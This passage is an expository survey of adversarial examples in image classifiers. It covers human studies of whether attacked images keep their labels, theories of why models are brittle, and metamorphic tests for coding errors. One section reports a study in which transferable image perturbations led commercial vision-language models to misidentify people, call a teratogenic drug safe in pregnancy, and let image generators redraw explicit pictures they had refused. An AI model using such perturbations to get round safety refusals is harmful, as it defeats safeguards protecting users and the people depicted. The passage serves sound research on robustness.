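Their less extreme example is an artificial task in which each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in space. Points at distance 1 from the centre belong to the inner class and points at distance 1.3 to the outer class, so nobody has to judge the correct label. The classifier calculates the distance but ignores ten of the 500 numbers, a defect that a coding mistake could easily cause. It still classifies nearly 100% of ordinary test points correctly.

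The robustness oracle can detect the classifier's defect when a tester starts from an outer point but miss it when the tester starts from an inner one. Suppose the tester starts from an outer point and shifts some of its length into the ten ignored numbers. The point is still 1.3 from the centre, but the classifier now measures a shorter distance and labels it "inner". The oracle correctly reports a failure. If the tester starts from an inner point and adds length in the ignored numbers until the point is 1.3 from the centre, the classifier still labels it "inner". That label is now wrong, but the oracle reports a pass.

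The oracle can also mark a correct prediction as a failure, as with the 3 that has become an 8. Retraining the model on such a picture with its old label would push it towards keeping the same prediction when the correct label changes, as the networks above do. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method at the time made models better at detecting such label changes while preserving their robustness in the usual sense.

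### The images that defeated the most robust model

Handwritten digits are unusually simple, and the relabelled ones came from a search designed to relabel them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied colour photographs under an ordinary attack. They had trained the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier to date, on 500 million mostly synthetic pictures. Their projections suggested that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90% even with unlimited data and computing power, and they wanted to know why.

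The researchers tested the model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team then labelled the altered versions of those pictures, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, did the same.

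The study counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. A single correct answer given with less confidence was not enough, because a person can pick the right class by luck. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727, or 28%, were invalid.

Bartoldson and colleagues divide the invalid pictures into two types. In 39% of them, about 284 pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. These are called "deceptive", such as a horse that now looks like a dog. The other 443 or so are called "ambiguous", meaning that they have several plausible readings or show no recognisable object.

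The usual score counts all 727 as the model's mistakes. Removing them changes the total but not the number of correct answers:

$$\frac{7371}{10000} = 73.71\%, \qquad \frac{7371}{10000 - 727} = \frac{7371}{9273} = 79.49\%.$$

Invalid pictures account for almost six percentage points of the apparent error rate. The remaining 1,902 errors are on pictures that a judge could still recognise, about a fifth of all the valid pictures.

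Invalid pictures help to explain why nobody reaches 100%, but not why people do so much better than the model. Assuming people would have recognised all 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their average accuracy was 90.46% on the full set and 96.46% on the valid pictures, about 17 points above the model's in both cases.

The numbers come from a small study with three participants, all of whom worked on the project and knew the collection. GPT-4 named the original class for only 44% of the pictures. The attack caused only some of the human errors. The participants' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some were hard to recognize even before the attack altered them.

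Nobody checked the 7,371 pictures that the model passed, and some of those may also have changed class, like the digits above. Removing them would lower the corrected score slightly. If 500 were invalid, for example, the score would be 6,871 out of 8,773, or 78.3%.

The model still held the record in 2026. RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Bunzel took the 186 models, ranks it first on CIFAR-10, as does *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the top model is for a variant of the same network with an extra processing step. RobustBench ranks the variant second because a stronger attack lowers its score to 73.10%. All these scores use the original labels, so invalid pictures affect them.

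### Why ordinary models give different results

The 28% figure probably does not apply to ordinary classifiers. A faint pattern that means nothing to people is usually enough to mislead an ordinary network. Such patterns don't mislead a very robust network, so the search also has to alter features that people rely on. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) supports this explanation. Small changes calculated with robust networks strongly affected which category people saw, while changes calculated with ordinary networks did not. The explanation also fits the 366 adversarial examples from DLFuzz, none of which had turned into a different object. With a fixed limit, the share of spurious failures may therefore rise as models become more robust.

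*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two examples. Attacks with perturbations within 8/255 made a strong defence classify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. When Fort showed the pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible answers, most people agreed with the model. Two pictures, judged using a short list, are weak evidence of how often this happens.

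The same note also documents spurious failures caused by a programming error in the attack. Other researchers had reported reducing the defence's accuracy to almost zero. Their program ran up to 20 rounds and kept each round within 8/255, but it measured the change from the previous round's picture instead of the original. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. The attack's developers acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured an accuracy above 20%, but on a stronger version of the defence, so the two results are not directly comparable.

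Ordinary networks produce spurious failures too, sometimes because the original label was too narrow. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with one label each, and reduced the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed each altered picture to five people and asked whether the network's answer was relevant to it. People accepted 22% of the answers. Counting an answer as right when at least four of the five people accepted it lowered the error rate from 92.04% to 76.78%.

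In one example, the network changed its answer from "jeep" to "ambulance" for a vehicle with a red cross on it. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label, and an attack can push the model from the official label to another reasonable one without altering the object. But a yes-or-no question makes it easy to agree, so some people who accepted "ambulance" might have said "jeep" if nobody had suggested an answer.

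### Choosing the limit

A tester would like to set $\varepsilon$ just below the point where labels start to change. Tramèr and colleagues define that point for a single picture as the size of the smallest change that gives it another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \|\Delta\| : F(x + \Delta) \notin \{F(x), \bot\} \}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, no picture within the limit belongs to another class, although some may be illegible. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, the oracle's label is wrong for at least one picture within the limit. A test normally uses the same $\varepsilon$ for every original picture $x$, but $\varepsilon^*(x)$ varies between them.

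Distance can also be misleading within a single picture. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added noise of the same Euclidean size to the original. The noise was invisible, but any limit on Euclidean distance that allows it also allows the pineapple. A perfect distance measure would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could label every picture correctly by comparing it with one example from each class.

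In practice, testers choose from a few customary values. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, show how much the choice matters. They attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one of the same design on CIFAR-10.

| Limit per colour value | Ordinary network, correct | Adversarially trained network, correct |
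|---|---|---|
| No change | 91.67% | 74.39% |
| 1/255 | 39.15% | 68.33% |
| 2/255 | 6.46% | 62.14% |
| 4/255 | 0.04% | 49.59% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 28.40% |

A limit of 2/255 already produces a failure on nearly every picture for the ordinary network. A larger limit adds almost no failures and lets the search damage the image more. The adversarially trained network still gets most pictures right at 2/255, so a tester who wants many failures has to use a larger limit and accept more doubtful labels.

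Redgrave and Czajka also asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. People rarely noticed changes of 1/255 but spotted more than 80% of those at 8/255. A noticeable change doesn't necessarily change the label, since a grainy photograph of a hummingbird still shows a hummingbird. But the result contradicts the common description of 8/255 as imperceptible, at least for larger photographs.

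In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) use that description for CIFAR-10 and assume that changes of 8/255 preserve the label. They regard 16/255 as mixed, with some pictures looking unchanged and others looking partly like another class, and find that changes of 32/255 often alter the label a person would give. The later study by Bartoldson and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption about 8/255, at least for attacks on very robust models.

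Adversarial training can harm a model if it keeps the original label for alterations that may change what a picture shows. Addepalli and colleagues show a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an alteration of 16/255, but standard adversarial training would still teach the model to call it a frog. Raising the limit on alterations during training from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced one standard method's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.12% to 64.93%.

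Addepalli and colleagues propose a rule that is better in principle. A model should keep its answer when the human label stays the same, change it when the human label changes, and may give any answer when the picture has no label. Applying this rule during training would require people to label every altered picture, which is far too expensive, so they use the model's own answers to strongly altered pictures in place of human labels.

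A recent human study is a reason to be careful with that substitute. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Sixty people then chose between the classifiers' answers. The generator made new pictures instead of altering existing ones, so the study does not test any distance limit.

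The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, close to chance. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in each pair always gave opposite answers and exactly one could match each person, so the informative result is that none of the four stood out. Seventeen other robust models, which had no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A robust model's answer is therefore some evidence of what people would see, but a poor substitute for asking them.

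A cautious tester can avoid most of these problems by keeping $\varepsilon$ small, but this leaves many valid inputs untested. Some large changes preserve the label. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people identified more than 93% of photographs covered with geometric patterns, at every level of difficulty, although some models did badly on such photographs. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), nobody yet knows whether a model that withstands small changes will also withstand large ones that keep the label.

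## Why a correctly written program can produce a brittle model

Many failures remain after a tester has discarded the invalid pictures and corrected the wrong labels. For example, a picture plainly shows a panda, but the model classifies it as a gibbon. The linear classifier with 100 weights showed that correct arithmetic can produce such a failure, but not why training would produce weights that allow it. Researchers have several explanations, none of which requires a mistake in the code.

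### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traces brittleness to the way training favours any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person could see it. A network can therefore learn to identify cats by a faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of cats, just as it can by their ears.

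They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

A useful feature is robust if it still points to the right class, on average, after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

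$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Suppose the strength of a fine texture averages 0.02 in photographs of cats and −0.02 in photographs of dogs. The texture helps tell them apart, but an attacker who can shift its strength by 0.03 can give a cat the texture of a dog without changing its ears or whiskers.

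The training code worked correctly in this example, because using the texture does improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple task, separating two bell-shaped clusters of points, in which even the best possible statistical fit can be brittle. Its brittleness depends on the shape of the clusters, not on any error in fitting them.

### Training on labels that look wrong

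To show that real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a standard collection such as CIFAR-10.
2. Assign each training picture a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat.
3. Alter the picture slightly, until the classifier gives the new class as its answer. A person still sees a cat.
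4. Label the altered picture "deer", and do the same for the whole training set.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
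| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, a network that learned only from the visible objects would call every cat a deer and get nearly every test picture wrong. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy on ten classes, so it learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for ordinary photographs of deer.

The random version gives higher accuracy but weaker evidence. Gabriel Goh, commenting on the paper in the online journal *Distill*, pointed out that the alterations might add a trace of a visible feature. With random labels, nothing else visible predicts the class, so the network could learn from that trace. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the fixed rule excludes this explanation, because the visible features then point strongly to the wrong class.

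Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another, an effect researchers call transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also misled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

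Another of their experiments shows that the same training procedure can give very different robustness depending on the data. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each training picture so that it contained mainly the features that this network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures then produced a fairly robust model. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this on CIFAR-10. Against changes of up to 3/255, the model trained on rebuilt pictures kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the originals.

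The benefit had almost disappeared at 8/255, where the model trained on rebuilt pictures scored 2.0% and an adversarially trained one scored 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which the rebuilt pictures still contained. This is easier to understand if robust and non-robust features overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of a particular dataset. If so, removing them would also remove some legitimate evidence about the class.

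### Adversarial examples without a useful pattern

Some adversarial examples are bugs, although the title of the 2019 paper suggests that none are. Nakkiran (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing examples that exploit a peculiarity of a single network. The search pushed each picture both towards a wrong answer from that network and towards the right answer from ten others trained for the same task. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures, using the fixed rule and a limit of 8/255.

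| | PGD | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Misleads a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled pictures: gives the correct label (a cat is "cat") | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the relabelled pictures: follows the rule (a cat is "deer") | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network, trained on Nakkiran's pictures, learned to call cats deer, as a person taught from the same pictures would have. The alterations had misled the attacked network nearly every time, but they contained almost nothing that helped with ordinary photographs.

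Nakkiran also built a task in which, by any reasonable definition, the data have no non-robust features. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

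In their response, Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They meant that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because a network without them can still rely on useful but fragile patterns. They also think their account is supported by the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer to other networks, since examples without a shared pattern should mislead only one network.

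Nakkiran's evidence therefore limits the theory without refuting it. In the response, Engstrom and colleagues also claim that networks trained on the rule-based labels prefer the invisible patterns to the visible objects. This claim is less secure because the preference seems to depend on the attack. Nakkiran's results with PGD support it when the limit is a Euclidean distance (33.2% correct labels against 27.3% that follow the rule), but show the reverse at 8/255.

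### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues measured how many adversarial examples are of Nakkiran's kind, which they call adversarial bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an alteration as a bug if it changed the attacked network's answer but hardly affected the copies' combined output. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that counted as bugs under the loosest of their three cut-offs.

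| Limit per colour value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

If a tester attacks an ordinary network with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, almost all the failures found will therefore be ones that similar networks share. At 1/255, most of the failures are specific to one set of weights.

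The two kinds also behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured pictures made by a search like Nakkiran's, the attacked network returned to the correct answer in about 86% of cases, whereas with ordinary PGD pictures it kept the wrong answer in 95%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it did not make the shared features harder to manipulate, since the average change needed was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds as ends of a continuous range, so the exact percentages depend on where they put the cut-off.

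This method can miss programming errors. The same program produces all the copies, so an error that distorts training would probably affect all of them. The resulting failures would transfer between the copies and look as if they came from a shared pattern in the data. Finding errors in the code requires tests designed for that purpose.

### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues explain which patterns a network uses, but not what happens inside the network when an attack succeeds. A newer explanation starts from how networks store information. A network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must therefore let some directions overlap, which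 is called superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this overlap causes interference, so that reading the value of one feature also picks up part of the others.

If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the value that the network reads for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

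Interference is the total that other active features add to one feature's reading because they overlap with it. An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can increase it by activating many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap with the one for "gibbon" by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "gibbon", although the animal in the picture hasn't changed.

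In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. They controlled superposition by changing how rare each feature was in the data, since the model stores more features when each is rarer. Across 30 trained models, vulnerability generally rose with superposition. It dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs, so their arrangement matters as well as the amount of superposition. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training made the models more robust and also reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

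Nobody can yet set the level of superposition in a full-sized network, so in those networks Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network trained to reconstruct the classifier's internal numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Reconstructions were more accurate for more robust classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial training with PGD also raised the number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Training with the one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, which fits the theory less well, though Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD being the stronger attack.

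The evidence from ResNet18 is much weaker than that from the toy model. Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no other reason for the better reconstruction, but activations that vary in only a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap. Sparse autoencoders are also an uncertain measuring tool. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

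*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) avoids this problem by studying features that researchers can read directly from the network. In its artificial task, each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The researchers could therefore recalculate the correct label after every alteration, which nobody can do for a photograph. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

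Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between the classes to calculate which alteration should work best. The alterations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where identical directions score 1 and random directions score 0. When they gave the layer as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each limit produced no adversarial example. Any alteration that changed the network's answer also changed the correct label.

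The same experiments offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently when the evidence for different classes varied independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. This complements Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which the training data also determine what the networks have in common.

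Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would change the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. This second network is closer to one that people would use, with an accuracy of 89.3% against 58.7% for the first. Overlap between the output classes therefore explains little about attacks on the second network, although features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but has not been shown to be necessary.

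### Whether "bug" is the right word

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a model can be brittle even when the code is correct, the labels are accurate and the training succeeds. People want the classifier to ignore patterns that they cannot see, but the usual loss function doesn't include that requirement. Adding it would make the brittleness a bug in the broad sense used in *Machine Learning Testing*, though still not a programming error.

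"Bug" suits Nakkiran's examples better, since they arise by accident from one particular set of weights. A network retrained from different initial weights will usually classify those pictures correctly, though it will have adversarial examples of its own. In the task with black and white pictures, the examples arose because some labels were incorrect and training continued until the network had memorised them. Those are faults in the data and the configuration, not in the source code.

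Superposition looks more like a design tradeoff. Gorton and Lewis argue that it lets a network behave like a much larger one, so removing it would reduce the network's capacity. An engineer might call that a limitation, but could fairly describe choosing a needlessly narrow layer, like those in the experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, as a design fault.

In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) propose treating the altered input as a fault external to the model, and ask how gradually the model's performance declines as the alteration grows. Engineers call a system fault-tolerant if it still meets its specification when a component fails. Earlier research on neural networks had studied internal faults, such as dead neurons.

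They measure performance by how many bits of information the model's answers give about the original labels. On photographs of house numbers, a perfect classifier would provide 3.2 bits. Two of their models started at about 2.5 and 2.75 bits. The first was trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and its performance declined more gradually under attack. Stevinson and colleagues found that strong weight decay makes attacks follow the overlaps between classes more closely. The two results are compatible because the second describes the form attacks take, not how often they succeed.

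In one test, Galloway and colleagues pushed every digit towards the next one, 0 towards 1 and 1 towards 2. Accuracy fell to zero, but the information that the model's predictions gave about the original labels first fell and then rose to the full 3.2 bits. They take this to mean that the pictures had become genuine examples of the new digits. The measurement alone doesn't show this, because a model that mistakes every 3 for a 4 and every 4 for a 5 also gives complete information about the original labels, even if people still see the original digits. Someone has to look at the pictures to find out which digits they show.

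The external-fault view is useful for comparing models, because we can measure how much each one tolerates without having to settle whether it is defective. It is less helpful for deciding what to repair. It is also awkward to call an input faulty when it is a picture that a person can easily label and that the system ought to handle.

### The same weakness in production systems

Most of these experiments use small pictures and research models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) tested commercial and openly released vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. The six main models were GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers also tested image generators from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They prepared their pictures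 on other, publicly available models, using techniques known for years. Most changes stayed within 8/255.

| What the altered picture caused | Altered pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model called a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8, each tried five times | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| The model failed to name the celebrity shown | 90 | 84.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 95.6% (Grok 4.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) |
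| The model named a particular other celebrity | 90 | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
| The generator agreed to redraw an explicit picture that it had refused before | 100 | 70% to 100%, depending on the generator and the target image |
| The generator agreed to edit a picture of a public figure | 100 | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |

GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not appear in the celebrity results because they decline to identify people. The sample of historical photographs is small, but the other rates are based on 90 or 100 pictures for each model.

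Some of the cases involve obvious risks. Five of the six main models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, said in all five attempts that an acne medicine known to cause birth defects was safe during pregnancy. In a shopping test, every model first recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, then reversed its advice after the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch.

A shared programming error is unlikely to explain these failures, since the models come from six different companies. The failures also don't resemble Nakkiran's bugs, which rarely cause errors in a second network. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to low-level visual representations that different models share, which agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' emphasis on shared features.

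The image generators' output is also some evidence that the alterations preserved the content of the pictures. In a manual check of 15% of the results, generators that accepted an altered photograph of a public figure usually still produced a picture of that person. The changes were somewhat visible, however, especially in high-resolution pictures. The medicine example needed a limit of 32/255, because models are good at reading the text on a package. For the same reason, altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed against every model tested, and the researchers had to alter the text as well.

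Long answers sometimes exposed the mistake. When asked about a common painkiller, Grok 4.2 warned against it and then discussed the acne medicine by name. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that models should explain their reasoning, so that an attentive user might notice the mistake. They do not expect a general defence soon. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because its answer would be honest and appropriate if the picture showed what the attacker wanted the model to see.

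## Tests designed to detect programming errors

Correct code can produce a brittle model, so an adversarial example does not show that the code is wrong. Dwarakanath and colleagues argue that no other single wrong classification shows a coding error either, because deficient data, a poor architecture or a wrongly learned function can produce the same wrong label.

Their remedy rests on software engineers' distinction between validation and verification. Validation checks whether a program is good enough for its purpose, for example by counting its mistakes on realistic photographs, while verification checks whether it follows its specification. For a classifier, the specification is the training algorithm, and the correct output is whatever that algorithm produces from the given training data. If all the training photographs of birds show them in flight, a correctly written program may well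 mislabel a bird on the ground.

Nobody can work out by hand what label and score a correct program should produce for a particular photograph. A tester can instead run the program on two related inputs and check that the outputs have a known relation to each other, called a metamorphic relation. For example, someone who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a sine program returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3. If the outputs break the relation, the program has an error. A program that satisfies it may still be wrong, since one that always returned 0 would pass this test.

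### Reordering the pixels

The first program that Dwarakanath and colleagues tested recognises handwritten digits, each a picture of 8 by 8 pixels, or 64 numbers. The machine learning library scikit-learn provides it as an example. Its classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary between two classes. Each training picture $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. Training assigns each picture a number $\alpha_i$ by minimising

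$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_i \alpha_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j) - \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

where each $\alpha_i$ must lie between 0 and a fixed limit, and the sum of all the $\alpha_i y_i$ must be 0. The score of a new picture $x$ is then

$$D(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

The sign of the score gives the class, and the size of the score indicates how confident the classifier is. $K$ is the kernel, a function that compares two pictures. The linear kernel is their dot product, $x \cdot z$, and the RBF kernel, $e^{-\gamma \|x - z\|^2}$, depends only on the distance between the two pictures.

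The pixel values enter both formulas only through $K$, so any change to the pictures that leaves $K$ the same for every pair also leaves the training problem and the scores the same. Reordering the pixels in the same way in every training and test picture is such a change, because dot products and squared distances are both sums over the pixels, and the order of the terms in a sum does not matter.

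Take two "pictures" of three numbers each, $u = (1, 2, 3)$ and $v = (4, 0, 2)$. Moving the first number to the end gives $u' = (2, 3, 1)$ and $v' = (0, 2, 4)$. Then

$$u \cdot v = 4 + 0 + 6 = 10, \qquad u' \cdot v' = 0 + 6 + 4 = 10,$$

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, \qquad \|u' - v'\|^2 = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14.$$

To use this as a test, the tester shuffles the 64 pixels, retrains the SVM and compares the results with the originals. A person could not read the shuffled digits, but an SVM with either kernel does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. Dwarakanath and colleagues allow the scores to differ by no more than a millionth.

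They prove three more relations for the SVM:

- Reordering the training examples changes nothing, because the same examples and constraints are still there.
- With the RBF kernel, adding a constant to every pixel of every picture changes nothing. Adding 1 to each number above gives (2, 3, 4) and (5, 1, 3), which are as far apart as before. Their dot product rises from 10 to 25, so the same proof does not work for the linear kernel.
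- With the linear kernel, multiplying a test picture by 2 and then by 3 changes the score in equal steps, so $D(2x) - D(x) = D(3x) - D(2x)$. If the sum in the formula for $D(x)$ is −1 and $b$ is 1.5, the three scores are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The class changes after the first score, but the relation still holds.

The last relation does not require retraining, so a tester can check it on a finished model without access to the training program.

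### Relations for a ResNet

The second program trains a ResNet, a deep network for classifying images, on CIFAR-10. Here a tester cannot shuffle the pixels freely, because the network's layers combine neighbouring pixels. To keep neighbouring pixels together, Dwarakanath and colleagues either reorder the red, green and blue values, which gives six versions of the data, or rotate and mirror the images, which gives eight.

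The first part of their argument is exact. For a single pixel, the first layer calculates a sum such as

$$i_r w_r + i_g w_g + i_b w_b,$$

where each $i$ is the brightness of a colour and each $w$ is a weight. If the data now list blue first, a network with its weights in the same new order gives the same sum. Every set of weights for the original pictures therefore has an equally good counterpart for the reordered ones.

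But training may not find that counterpart. It starts from random weights, and after the reordering the same starting weights multiply different colours, so the two runs adjust their weights differently and usually end with different ones. Dwarakanath and colleagues can therefore require only that the results be close, relying on their own and others' experiments in which such runs ended with a similar loss.

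To set a tolerance, they first removed the randomness they could control. With a fixed random seed, the program gave identical results on a CPU but not on a GPU, for reasons they could not determine. They then trained the network on every version of the data, calculated the standard deviation of the test loss across the versions at each recorded step, and took the largest value. For correct code, this value was at most 4.8 across four datasets and four network designs. They counted anything above 9 as evidence of an error.

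Two further relations are exact and need no retraining. This program rescales every picture by subtracting the mean $\mu$ of its pixel values and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$. If a tester multiplies a picture by a positive constant $k$ first, the mean and the standard deviation change by the same factor, so the constant cancels:

$$\frac{kx - k\mu}{k\sigma} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

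The program's preprocessing converts pixel values of 2, 4 and 6 to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and does the same to values of 4, 8 and 12, so rescaling a picture's pixel values before giving it to the program has no effect. A classifier without that preprocessing could violate these relations and still be correct.

### Which inserted errors the tests caught

To test how well the relations work, Dwarakanath and colleagues used MutPy, a tool that makes copies of a program, each with one small change. They discarded copies that crashed or produced the same output as the original. For the ResNet, they also discarded copies that differed only in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights at each step.

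| Program | Copies generated | Copies kept | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, linear kernel | 52 | 6 | 6 |
| SVM, RBF kernel | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| ResNet | 459 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 561 | 28 | 20 (71%) |

The total of 71% is somewhat inflated because it counts the same six SVM errors twice, once for each kernel. Counting each error once gives 14 out of 22, or 64%. The rate for the neural network alone is 50%.

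The six SVM errors are also all of the same kind. Each makes the program read the label from the wrong column of the data file and so treat a pixel value as the digit's label. Reordering the pixels puts a different pixel in that column, which changes the labels and therefore the results. Reordering the training examples does not reveal the error, because each example keeps the same wrong label.

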